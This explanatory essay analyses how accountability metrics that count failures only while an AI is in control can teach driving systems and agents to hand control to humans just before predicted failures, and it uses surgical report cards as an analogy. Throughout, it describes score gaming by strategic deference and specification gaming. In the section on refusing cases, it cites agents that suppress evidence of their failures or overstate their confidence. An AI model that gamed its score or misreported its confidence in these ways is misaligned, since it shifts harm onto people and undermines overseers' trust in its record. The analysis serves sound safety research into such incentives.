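# How accountability metrics can teach AI systems to defer to humans strategically

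## What it means to count failures only while the AI is in control

An accountability metric is a score that assigns each failure in a task to the party who answers for it. When an AI system and a person share a task, an obvious way to assign each failure is by who was in control when it happened. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway with a person in the driver's seat, and a lorry has stopped across the lane. One second before impact, the driving system sounds a chime and returns control to the person, who has no time to react, and the car hits the lorry. If the company behind the system counts only the crashes that happen while the system is driving, it won't count this one against the system.

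The company's record is invented here, but the timing is realistic. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reported in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) that in sixteen Tesla crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, the Autopilot driver-assistance system gave up control less than a second before impact on average. NHTSA did not suggest that Autopilot did this to protect a statistic.

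If failures lower an AI system's score only while the system is in control, handing over control just before a failure keeps the score up. A system that learns from this score might learn to hand control to a human whenever it predicts a failure, whether or not the human can do any better.

### Who has control, and who gets the failure

Control over a task belongs to whoever chooses the next action, which makes it narrower than responsibility. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes of automated cars, grades systems by level. A Level 2 system can steer and brake at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged and supervise it for the whole trip. A Level 3 system takes over all of the driving in some circumstances, and the driver must be ready to take it back whenever the system signals.

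A handoff is a system-initiated transfer of control over a task from the AI to a human. If a driver grabs the wheel unprompted, that is not a handoff.

An in-control metric counts a failure against the system only if the system was in control when it happened. An outcome-following metric counts the final outcome of the task against the system even after a handoff, so a car crash counts against the driving system no matter who was steering. A compromise is to add an attribution window, a period after a handoff during which a failure still counts against the party that gave up control.

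Real windows vary a good deal. Under NHTSA's order, a manufacturer must report a sufficiently serious crash if the system was engaged at any time from thirty seconds before the crash until its end, so the lorry crash would reach the regulator. Tesla uses five seconds in its own safety statistics. The company's note on its method, which the car-news site InsideEVs quotes, includes any crash in which Autopilot went off within five seconds before impact. Tesla describes this as a way to keep the statistics conservative, and compared with having no window it is. Here is how each rule treats the same crash, depending on when the system let go:

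| Handoff before the crash | In-control metric, no window | Five-second window | Thirty-second window | Outcome-following metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | not counted | counted | counted | counted |
| 10 seconds | not counted | not counted | counted | counted |
| 60 seconds | not counted | not counted | not counted | counted |

How much a window helps therefore depends on how far ahead the system can predict a crash. A system that predicts one ten seconds ahead can keep it from being counted under the five-second rule by handing over control immediately, but not under the thirty-second rule.

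### Agents, policies and rewards

Whether any of this changes behaviour depends on how the score gets into the system. The standard picture comes from reinforcement learning, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. An agent is something that takes actions in an environment and gets observations back. Its policy is the rule that turns its current state into its next action. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, and the agent's goal is a policy that makes the expected total as large as possible:

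V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here E means the average over all possible random outcomes, and T is the last step. Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for finding such a policy. In the simplest versions, the agent tries actions, and the training algorithm makes the ones that led to higher totals more likely.

For the car, an in-control reward could be −1 at the moment of a crash if the system is driving, and 0 otherwise. An outcome-following reward would be −1 for any crash on the trip. The two rewards differ only when a crash follows a handoff. Such trips might be a tiny fraction of the data, so a designer could easily pick one reward over the other without much thought.

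A designer may also never put either number into training. Many metrics only judge a finished system, and a metric of that kind teaches the system nothing, because the policy already exists when somebody computes the score. It can still favour the wrong behaviour. One example is τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customers' requests under a company's rules. The test checks mainly whether the database ends up in the right state. Some tasks call for refusing a refund, and a refusal leaves the database as it was. So an agent that returns immediately without doing anything passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports. Nobody trained that agent to exploit the test. (It doesn't hand anything to a human either, so this is an example of a metric that pays for inaction and nothing more.)

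The difference between a reward and an evaluation metric becomes less clear once developers act on the metric. If a company builds twenty versions of a driving system and ships the one with the fewest failures while in control, the metric has shaped the deployed system without any reward signal. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests working out which actions a pattern of thinking would lead to, then tracing whether those actions help the pattern survive into the deployed system. The essay's worked example is a coding agent in reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning applies to a company choosing among finished versions.

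*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues blame such cases on the specification, not the learning algorithm. The same would apply to a car that learned to give up control before crashes, because its algorithm would have worked correctly.

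### Warranted handoffs and strategic deference

Many handoffs are desirable. Let p be the chance of failure if the AI keeps control, and q the chance if the human takes over. A handoff is warranted if it lowers the total expected harm, counting the human's errors and time.

Machine-learning researchers call the formal version of this "learning to defer". A model either makes a prediction or passes the case to an expert. Training minimises the sum of the model's loss on the cases it keeps, the expert's loss on the cases it passes on, and a penalty c for each call on the expert. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state the best rule for a fixed model, which is to pass a case on when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, that means p − q ≥ c. Without the term for the expert's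 loss, the problem becomes an older one, "learning to reject", which doesn't explicitly model what happens to the cases passed on. An in-control metric also leaves out the expert's loss, and because it counts only failures, it leaves out c as well.

It is easy to leave out q without noticing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study language models that can either carry out a decision or escalate it to a human. A wrong action has an error cost, and an escalation has a labour cost. Expected cost is lowest if the model escalates whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the labour cost divided by the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. But they take the human's preference as the right answer, so in their model the human is never wrong and q is zero. That seems reasonable when the task is to guess which of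 two films a user would rate higher, but not when the task is driving, where humans also make mistakes.

Counting the human's errors too can change whether the AI should escalate. Say the AI is right 70% of the time, an error carries a penalty of 4, and an escalation carries a penalty of 1. Acting has an average penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so escalating looks better at 1. But if the human is also wrong 30% of the time, the average penalty for escalating is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. Escalating is warranted here only if the human errs less than 5% of the time.

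A system defers strategically when it hands control to a human because doing so improves its own score, whether or not it lowers total harm. A strategic handoff can also be warranted, since "warranted" describes the handoff's expected effect and "strategic" describes what the policy is responding to.

The two policies are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose two cars each approach roadworks where the lane markings contradict each other, and each asks its driver to take over eight seconds out. Both drivers are awake and steer through safely, and the cars' logs are identical. The first car's policy compares its own chance of crashing with the driver's, and it hands over because an alert driver reads roadworks better than it does. The second car's policy responds only to its own chance of crashing. It hands over whenever a crash is likely, because a crash after the handover doesn't count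 against it. If both drivers were dozing, the first car would keep control and slow down, while the second would hand over exactly as before. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on behavioural selection, argues that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

The outcome of a single handoff doesn't show whether the handoff was right. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, handing off is right unless the driver's time is very valuable, but the car still crashes three times in ten.

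"Strategic" here describes a policy that tracks the score, and implies neither intention nor deceit. A plain table of rules would qualify if training had filled it with entries like "let go when a crash becomes likely", even though a table has no concept of blame. A language model that reasons in words about its own score would also qualify. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that pursue revenue or engagement. It says such an objective "need not be malicious or explicitly designed", and cites evidence that ordinary tuning on human feedback can induce manipulative behaviour.

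### Refusing a case and giving it up partway

A system can also keep a failure off its record through selection, which means refusing a risky case at the start, much as a surgeon with a public report card might turn away a very sick patient. In transfer, the system takes the case but gives it up partway, as the car did.

*The Confidence Game* models how an agent can benefit from influencing when its performance is observed. The agent reports its confidence to a user, who either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself at a higher cost. She finds out how the agent performs only if she delegates. By reporting low confidence, an agent that expects to fail can therefore "suppress evidence by inducing its own rejection", losing the fee but keeping its reputation.

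The fee gives an agent a reason to take cases and so to overstate its confidence, and in practice this incentive may be stronger than the incentive to under-report. In the model, agents under-report their confidence only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority. When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role, it mostly overstated its confidence, claiming high confidence on 56% of the tasks that its own information indicated it would probably fail. A metric that only counts failures while the AI is in control gives an agent no reason to take cases, so it matters whether the score also includes coverage, the share of cases that a system handles itself.

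Learning to defer, in the form above, belongs with selection because the model decides once, when the case arrives. So does abstention, where the model gives no answer and usually scores zero. Abstention is a weaker comparison because no human has to answer the question instead, so results about it apply by analogy to an AI handing control to a person.

Timing matters for transfer but mostly not for selection. The value of q depends on when the person takes over. A driver who gets the wheel thirty seconds before the roadworks is in a much better position than one who gets it a second before. By then the system has also set the speed and the lane. A person who had driven from the start might never have been in that situation, so a late transfer can do harm that an early refusal would have avoided.

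### Three questions for the evidence

The worry about learned handoffs bundles together three claims, and it's quite possible for some to be true and others false.

We can mostly calculate whether the metric makes early handoff the best policy, given p, q, the attribution window and anything else the score includes. The main empirical input is how well the system can predict its own failures.

Training may never find that policy, even if it is optimal. The agent has to recognise the states that lead to failure and have tried handing over control in them. Serious failures are often rare, and Murphy notes that learning is hard when the reward is zero for almost all states and actions. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so if a small agent doesn't learn the policy, that is only weak evidence that a large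 one won't. Evidence from surgeons and hospitals can show whether people find such policies when scores put pressure on them, but this evidence is also by analogy, because people are not reinforcement learners.

An AI system could hand off control to improve its score and still do good, if the people who take over are much less likely to fail. A metric that counts failures only while the AI is in control can't be used to tell whether these handoffs cause harm, because that requires a record of what happened after the human took over and an estimate of what the AI would have done had it kept going.

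## Theory: when handing off improves the score, and when it reduces harm

A little algebra shows that an in-control metric can reward unwarranted handoffs. Let L be the harm from one failure and k the burden of one handoff (mostly the human's time), both in the same units. As before, p is the chance of failure if the AI keeps control, and q is the chance if the human takes over.

Keeping control has an expected harm of pL. Handing over has an expected harm of qL + k, because the human might fail too and the takeover itself costs something. So a handoff lowers total harm only when

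(p − q)L > k

We call this the harm rule. When L is 1, it is the learning-to-defer rule that Soen and colleagues state. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which is about buying answers from experts, gives the same condition when it says that asking an expert is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

Now suppose an agent's score comes from an in-control metric, with a charge of k for each handoff. Keeping control still costs it pL on average. Handing off costs it k and nothing more, because the human's failures go on somebody else's record. The agent therefore does best by handing off when

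pL > k

We call this the in-control rule. It assumes a favorable version of the metric, since a metric that only counts failures wouldn't penalize handoffs at all, and handing off would improve the agent's score whenever p is above zero.

The in-control rule does not depend on q. The two rules disagree when p lies between k/L and k/L + q, a band of width q, so the AI makes more unwarranted handoffs when the human is worse. Near the bottom of the band, each unwarranted handoff adds almost qL of harm.

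### Three drivers

Suppose L = 100, k = 2 and p = 0.10 (all numbers in this example are assumed). A car hands control to a different driver on each of three occasions. One driver is alert, one is dozing, and one is awake but no better than the car at driving in thick fog.

| Who takes over | q | Expected harm if the car keeps control | Expected harm if it hands off | Warranted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
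| Alert driver | 0.01 | 10 | 1 + 2 = 3 | yes |
| Dozing driver | 0.30 | 10 | 30 + 2 = 32 | no |
| Driver in fog | 0.10 | 10 | 10 + 2 = 12 | no |

Under the in-control rule the car hands off all three times, because pL is 10 and k is only 2. Here is how that compares with never handing off, and with handing off only to the alert driver:

| Policy | Expected failures on the car's record | Expected failures in total | Cost on the in-control metric | Total expected harm |
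| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand off all three times | 0 | 0.41 | 6 | 47 |
| Never hand off | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hand off only to the alert driver | 0.20 | 0.21 | 22 | 23 |

The policy with the perfect score leads to nearly twice as many failures as the best policy. Most of the harm comes from handing off to the dozing driver. Handing off in fog doesn't change the number of crashes but uses up the driver's attention, so someone looking only at crashes would miss that effect.

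An agent that responds only to p can't find the best policy here, since p is 0.10 in all three cases.

### Why a perfect human hides the flaw

If q is zero, the harm rule becomes the in-control rule. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced learning to defer, proved a more general version of this. If whoever receives the cases has a constant loss, as a perfect human does, learning to defer and learning to reject have equivalent training objectives, given suitable penalties.

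In principle, adding 5 to k in the example above would account for a human who fails 5% of the time on everything. The problem is harder when q varies from case to case. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. Passing those cases to the doctor would be a mistake, however unsure the model is.

Some recent work still assumes that the human is always right. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that either answers a question or sends it to a queue of experts, who "always provide the correct answer". The best policy is to defer when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is pL > k. This is correct under the assumption, which is reasonable for maths questions that come with an answer key. But the setup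 can't test for strategic deference, because agents following the in-control rule and the harm rule would make identical choices. The same is true of the film-rating task in which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take the human's preference as the right answer. A useful test would hold p fixed, vary q, and check whether the agent's handoffs change.

The best measurements of how much is lost in practice by ignoring q come from handoffs between machines, so they bear on humans only by analogy. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They replayed an agent to a given point in a task and then ran every option from there: carrying on, handing over to an expert program, or quitting. This gave them the outcomes of the choices not taken, which ordinary logs never contain. When the predicted chance of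 failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. In most of the cases where quitting was best, the task could no longer be saved, so handing over would have wasted the expert's time.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of monitor to predict either failure or the value of intervening. The monitor trained to predict failure fell short of the best choice in hindsight by an average of 0.51 points of utility, compared with 0.09 for the one trained to predict the value of intervening. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with the language model GPT-5.4 taking over, a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed off less often than one triggered by predicted failure (35% of tasks against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

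A takeover can also ruin a task that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, split the effect of an intervention into a share r of failing runs that it rescues and a share d of succeeding runs that it spoils. The chance of failure after the intervention is then

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d

which is lower than p only if p > d/(r + d). In their experiments a small critic model watched an agent, and when it predicted failure it either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. The critic was good at this. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one, was 0.94. Yet it cut one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64% to 38%. In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. That agent failed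 89% of the time, and intervening helped a little. The agents kept control throughout, so these were not handoffs, but a person who takes over partway can also rescue a task or spoil it.

A designer who wants the harm rule therefore needs an estimate of q for each case, which is hard to get. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that whatever part of the system decides who handles a case must know where the human is better. They conclude that this is unattainable when the human relies on information the system can't observe. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that fraud analysts might review only the 5% of purchases the model was least sure about, so there is no record of how they would do on the rest. A system can hand off badly because nobody knows q, even when its score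 gives it no incentive to.

### Chow's rule and coverage

The in-control rule dates from 1970, when C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may decline to classify an input for a fixed penalty λ. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe the best such classifier in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. It declines when the probability of its most likely class falls below 1 − λ. Since p is one minus that probability, it declines when p > λ. Setting λ = k/L gives the in-control rule.

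Chow's rule is right for the problem Chow set, in which declining costs the same every time. A scanner that leaves smudged digits for a clerk to type in comes close to this. Learning to defer adds the human's loss to that fixed cost, and an in-control metric takes it out again. (Whether training by gradient descent actually arrives at Chow's threshold is a separate, empirical matter.)

The related framework of selective classification limits how often the model may decline instead of penalizing it each time it does. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) notes that this framework doesn't assume an expert will handle the declined cases. Selective classification tracks coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, and selective risk, the error rate on those cases.

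Publishing coverage next to the failure count would reveal the car that hands off to all three drivers, because its coverage is zero. But coverage doesn't show which drivers received the cases. A car that hands off only to the alert driver and a car that hands off only to the dozing driver each keep two cases out of three, with 0.20 expected failures on their own records. Including failures after the handoff, the expected total is 0.21 for the first car and 0.50 for the second.

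### When to let go

So far the agent has decided only once. A driving system can hand over at any moment, and q changes while it waits.

Suppose a driving system will certainly crash in ten seconds if it keeps control, and can predict this. It earns 1 point for each second in control and loses 100 points for a failure that counts against it. The driver fails with a chance of 0.05 given ten seconds' warning, 0.20 given five seconds and 0.90 given one second. If the driver fails, the crash comes at the same moment it would have come anyway. These are again stipulated numbers, not measurements of real drivers. The system's expected score depends on when it lets go and on the attribution window:

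| Warning to the driver | Points for control | Driver's chance of failing | Score with no window | Score with a 5-second window | Score with a 30-second window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Just over 5 seconds | almost 5 | about 0.20 | almost 5 | almost 5 | about −15 |
| 5 seconds | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | −15 | −15 |
| 1 second | 9 | 0.90 | 9 | −81 | −81 |
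| No handoff | 10 | – | −90 | −90 | −90 |

With no window, the system scores best by keeping control until the last second, and the driver then crashes nine times in ten. With a five-second window, it scores best by handing over just over five seconds before the crash, and the driver crashes about one time in five. With a thirty-second window, it can't hand over early enough to avoid the penalty if the driver crashes, so it scores best by handing over immediately, and the driver crashes one time in twenty. If the driver's chance of failing rises steadily between ten and five seconds before the crash, waiting during that stretch doesn't help the system, because each second of delay earns 1 point but adds 3 points of expected penalty.

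With neither a window nor a reward for time in control, the system would score zero whether it gave the driver ten seconds or one, so the in-control metric alone would give it no reason to wait.

Uncertainty gives the system another reason to wait. Suppose that ten seconds before reaching a shape on the road, the system estimates a 20% chance that it is a stopped lorry and an 80% chance that it is the harmless shadow of a bridge. One second before reaching it, the system will be able to tell which it is. L = 100, k = 2 and the driver are as before, but the system no longer earns points for control. The total expected harm is 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 if the system hands over now, and 0.2 × (2 + 90) = 18.4 if it waits and hands over only if the shape is a lorry. But an in-control metric with no window gives the system an expected penalty of 2 for handing over now and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for waiting, so waiting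 gets a fifth of the penalty despite causing about six times the expected harm.

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, in which one must choose when to stop gathering evidence and commit. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small language model that can escalate to a larger one partway through an answer. At each step, the small model compares the expected loss from escalating, including the chance that the larger model is also wrong, with the expected loss from continuing. Shaikh proves that the best policy is a threshold on the small model's estimated chance of success, which can change from step to step. At the last step, the condition for escalating is (p − q)L > k. At earlier steps, waiting has some value because new evidence may make escalation unnecessary.

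In Shaikh's basic model, though, the larger model is equally reliable whether the handoff comes early or late, which isn't true of a driver. Lin and colleagues observe that help is most valuable before an irreversible step, so a system that minimises harm has to weigh what it might learn by waiting against what the human loses. On an in-control metric without a window, the penalty is k whenever the handoff happens, so the metric doesn't count the human's loss.

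Sequential versions of learning to defer, by contrast, encourage early handoffs. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) compare deferring to a clinician now with deferring one step later, taking into account the patient's long-term outcome, any later deferrals and a fixed penalty for each deferral. The resulting "pre-emptive" policy defers from the earliest point at which delay would probably make the outcome worse. Each deferral in their model lasts one step, after which the algorithm decides again, so the handoff is less demanding than asking someone to take over a moving car. *ReDAct* (2026) similarly lets a small language model defer single actions to a larger one, in simulated worlds where mistakes are irreversible and compound.

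### Handoffs that pile up outside the window

Real logs could show whether a system's handoffs respond to its score in the five-second case. If they do, a chart of the time between each handoff and the failure (or the moment when the failure would have come) should show a cluster just above five seconds, outside the attribution window, and a gap just below. Nothing special happens on a road exactly five seconds before a crash, so a system that follows the harm rule should not produce this pattern.

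A pile could have a cause other than the score. For example, the designers may have decided that drivers should always get at least six seconds. To find out, one can change the window, then either retrain the system or select a new version using the changed score. If the pile moves with the window, the score is very probably responsible.

Real piles would be blurrier than the table suggests, because no system can predict exactly when a crash will happen. In the example, a system loses 1 point if it hands off a second too early and about 20 if it hands off slightly too late, so one with unreliable timing would hand off earlier to leave a margin. The gap inside the window might then be easier to spot than the pile outside it.

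With no window, the theory predicts that handoffs will cluster in the last second. Such a cluster is much weaker evidence, since a system that notices lorries too late would produce the same pattern. A cluster just outside a thirty-second window would be easier to interpret but less alarming, at least if drivers cope well with thirty seconds' warning.

### Why failures per hour in control mislead

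Handing off the riskiest hours can also improve a rate, such as failures per hour in control. The rate gives a system no credit for hours it didn't drive, but handoffs remove these hours from the denominator and any failures in them from the numerator.

Suppose a system drives for 1,000 hours. It fails at a rate of 1 per thousand hours in 900 ordinary hours and 50 per thousand in 100 hard hours, so the expected total is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 failures. A new version hands off all the hard hours and otherwise drives exactly as before, so its expected total is 0.9 failures in 900 hours, or 1 per thousand. The published rate has dropped by 83%, but the driving is no better. If humans fail at a rate of 80 per thousand in the hard hours, they add 8 failures, and the combined total rises from 5.9 to 8.9.

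Comparisons between the AI and humans are distorted even more. On these records, the AI fails once per thousand hours and the humans who take over fail eighty times, so the AI looks eighty times safer. In the hard hours, the only ones for which the example gives both rates, the AI's true rate is 50 failures per thousand hours and the humans' is 80.

Statisticians call this informative censoring. In survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, an observation is censored if it ends before the event happens. Standard methods assume that the reason it ended is unrelated to the risk of the event, as when a patient leaves a drug trial to take a job in another city. If patients leave because they are getting worse, the results from those who remain make the drug look better than it is. A handoff prompted by a predicted failure biases the failure rate in the same way, and a longer record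 would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Lin and colleagues encounter a milder form of the problem when they test whether agents' confidence matches their success. They can score confidence at step 40 only on the runs that reach that step, and this group "shrinks and drifts" as the runs get longer. Handing off the runs that look likely to fail makes the drift systematic, because it tends to leave the better runs in the group.

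Missing outcomes can mislead the system as well as its evaluator. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system learns the right answer only for questions it passes on. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of question, it stops passing those questions on and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. An in-control record, by contrast, contains outcomes only for the cases the AI kept. Leitão and colleagues describe the same difficulty in fraud detection, where a purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if somebody approves it.

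### Deferring because the human knows something

Safety researchers often want an AI to defer to humans, and *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, is a well-known model of why it would. In the model, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure how good the action would be for her. If she is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

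For example, suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to her (these numbers are not from the paper). Acting straight away is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. She knows whether the action is good, but the robot doesn't. If the robot waits, she allows the action only when it is good, which is worth 3 on average.

If she decides by tossing a coin, her choice carries no information, and waiting is worth only 0.5. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 3 − 5e, so the robot should stop deferring once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that a responsible car wouldn't offer a child that young any way to turn it off.

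A car that followed the in-control rule would hand the toddler the wheel as soon as pL exceeded k. In the Off-Switch Game, the only reason to defer is the quality of the human's judgement, but that quality has no effect on an agent that isn't scored on what happens after the handoff. The game gives the robot and the human the same payoff whichever of them makes the decision, much as an outcome-following metric would. One difference is that the human in the game gets a veto and doesn't have to finish the task herself.

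Even a perfectly rational human can be the wrong person to decide if she is missing information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that is about to run code to delete files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Modern code crashes an old system (−5), whereas old code fails harmlessly on a modern one (−1). If the assistant always asks before running code, the pair's average payoff is 1. If it asks only about modern code and runs old code without asking, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also use the phrase "strategic AI deference", but for deference that helps the pair coordinate, which is nearly the opposite of deferring to protect a score.

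Missing information also adds to the danger of late handoffs, because the driver hasn't seen what the car has been tracking.

### Do the assumptions hold?

All of this assumes that the agent can predict its failures, that it loses little by handing off, and that later outcomes never affect its score.

The evidence on prediction is mixed. Lin and colleagues ran four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. But a policy can respond to risk without reporting it accurately. Separate monitors also do better than stated confidence. A critic built by Vasudev and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.94 with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the failure score in Zhang and colleagues' experiments reached 0.74.

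The in-control rule doesn't always require an agent to predict its failures well. In the three-driver example, k/L is 0.02, so handing off improves the score whenever the risk of failure is above 2%. An agent that fails on 10% of its cases and can't tell which ones would hand off every case. Prediction matters more when k/L is higher, and it matters a great deal for timing the handoff. Shaikh identifies "confidently wrong" estimates as the main way escalation fails, and an agent with such estimates would keep control and have the failure counted on its record. So if an agent follows the in-control rule, the failures on its record will mostly be those whose risk it underestimated.

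Handoffs can also create a queue. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, every question sent to the experts makes later questions wait longer. If at most one question leaves the queue per round and no new ones arrive, the expected penalty for clearing b waiting questions is proportional to b(b + 1)/2, so the penalty for ten questions is 55 times the penalty for one. This would curb handoffs in a busy call centre, provided that the agent's score includes the penalty, but not in a car, where the driver is already in the seat and no queue forms.

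Losing reward with each handoff works like a higher k. If the agent in the three-driver example lost 15 points of reward per handoff, it would keep control every time, even when the alert driver was available. Either one reduces the number of handoffs, but doesn't direct them to people who can cope.

As for later outcomes, some of them usually do get back to the system's developer, through complaints, lawsuits or customers who leave. Suppose a fraction f of the failures that follow a handoff eventually count against the agent. It then does best by handing off when

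(p − fq)L > k

With f = 0 this is the in-control rule, and with f = 1 it is the harm rule. Fairly modest feedback prevents the worst handoffs. The agent stops handing over to the dozing driver once f reaches about 0.27, but it keeps bothering the driver in the fog until f reaches 0.8. The relevant f is the one in the score used to train the policy. If a training episode ends at the handoff and nothing afterwards affects the reward, f is zero in training, however many complaints the company later receives.

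## Surgeons and hospitals that avoid risky patients

Heart surgeons have worked for decades under a score with much the same gap as an in-control metric. In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing how many patients at each hospital died after coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries of the heart. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November of that year (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003, *Is More Information Better?*). Researchers have argued ever since about whether surgeons responded by turning away the patients most likely to die.

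This evidence applies to AI only by analogy, and it concerns which patients are accepted for surgery rather than handoffs partway through a task. But hospital records also cover patients who never had the operation, so researchers can check whether better scores coincided with better results for everyone who might have needed the operation.

### Who is missing from a surgical report card

The basic figure on a report card is deaths divided by operations. A death usually counts if it happens during the same hospital stay or within thirty days of surgery, according to Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. The card is therefore fairly strict about the patients a surgeon accepts. It counts a death in intensive care two weeks after surgery against her, even though other people are looking after the patient by then. But a patient who never has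 the operation appears in neither number, so the card doesn't show his death if he is given drugs instead and dies at home.

Suppose 200 people need bypass surgery (the numbers are invented). The operation carries a 2% risk of death for 190 of them. The other ten are very ill, with a 20% risk of death if they have the operation and a 40% risk if they don't. A surgeon who operates on everyone can expect 3.8 + 2 = 5.8 deaths, a rate of 2.9%. If she turns away the ten, she can expect 3.8 deaths in 190 operations, and her rate drops to 2.0%, but the expected deaths among the ten double from 2 to 4. In the notation used for handoffs, p is 0.2 and q is 0.4 for these ten patients, and the raw death rate doesn't depend on q.

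Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, show that a provider who cares only about her score, the average outcome among the patients she treats, does best by treating only the type of patient with the best expected outcome. They prove that the resulting loss to patients, compared with the best possible policy, can be arbitrarily large. Some of the loss comes from refusing sick patients who would have gained a lot from surgery. The rest comes from operating on healthy patients who would have done better without it, because their results still look good.

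Report cards in New York and Pennsylvania adjusted death rates for risk. A statistical model used factors such as age and other illnesses to predict each patient's chance of dying, and the card compared actual deaths with predicted ones. In the example, a perfect model would predict 5.8 deaths for the surgeon who operates on everyone and 3.8 for the surgeon who turns ten people away. Both surgeons would be rated average, so the second would gain nothing by turning people away.

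### Why surgeons might still turn patients away

Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why risk adjustment might not be enough. One is that surgeons have information about patients that the risk-adjustment model lacks. A database may record that a patient has diabetes but not how badly it has damaged his body. A surgeon who examines him can see that he is sicker than the model predicts, decline him, and accept someone healthier than the model predicts.

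Weak surgeons have a separate reason to avoid risky patients, one that doesn't require private knowledge. If good and bad surgeons differ mostly in how they do on hard cases, a bad surgeon who takes only easy ones will get results almost as good as anyone's. People reading the report card can't confidently tell her apart from her better colleagues.

The last reason is that sicker patients add more noise to a surgeon's results, even if the model is right on average. Whether a patient dies has a variance of 0.16 if the risk is 20% and about 0.02 if it is 2%, so the sicker patient adds roughly eight times as much variance to the gap between actual and predicted deaths. A surgeon who does few operations could fall to the bottom of the table through bad luck, and Dranove and colleagues argue that the harm to her reputation would outweigh the gain from an equal run of good luck.

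### Counting heart-attack patients instead of surgical patients

Studies that look only at people who had surgery can't show whether report cards helped, because report cards may change who has surgery. So Dranove and colleagues also followed elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Heart attacks are emergencies, and patients usually stay at the first hospital they reach, so surgeons have little influence over who is in this group. Many of these patients are candidates for a bypass, and 16% of them had one in 1994.

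The study used data from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, covering about 1.77 million heart-attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients. It measured how sick patients were beforehand by what hospitals had been paid for their care in the previous year. It estimated the effect of the report cards using difference in differences, which meant taking the change in New York and Pennsylvania after report cards arrived and subtracting the change in other states over the same period.

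Between 1990 and 1994, prior-year spending on bypass patients fell by 7.0% in the two report-card states and rose by 0.1% in all other states. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the report-card states and 9.4% elsewhere. So compared with other states, bypass patients were getting healthier, but the people who might need surgery were not. The regression estimates of the fall in bypass patients' severity range from 3.7% to 5.3%, depending on the measure and on when the New York report cards are assumed to have taken effect.

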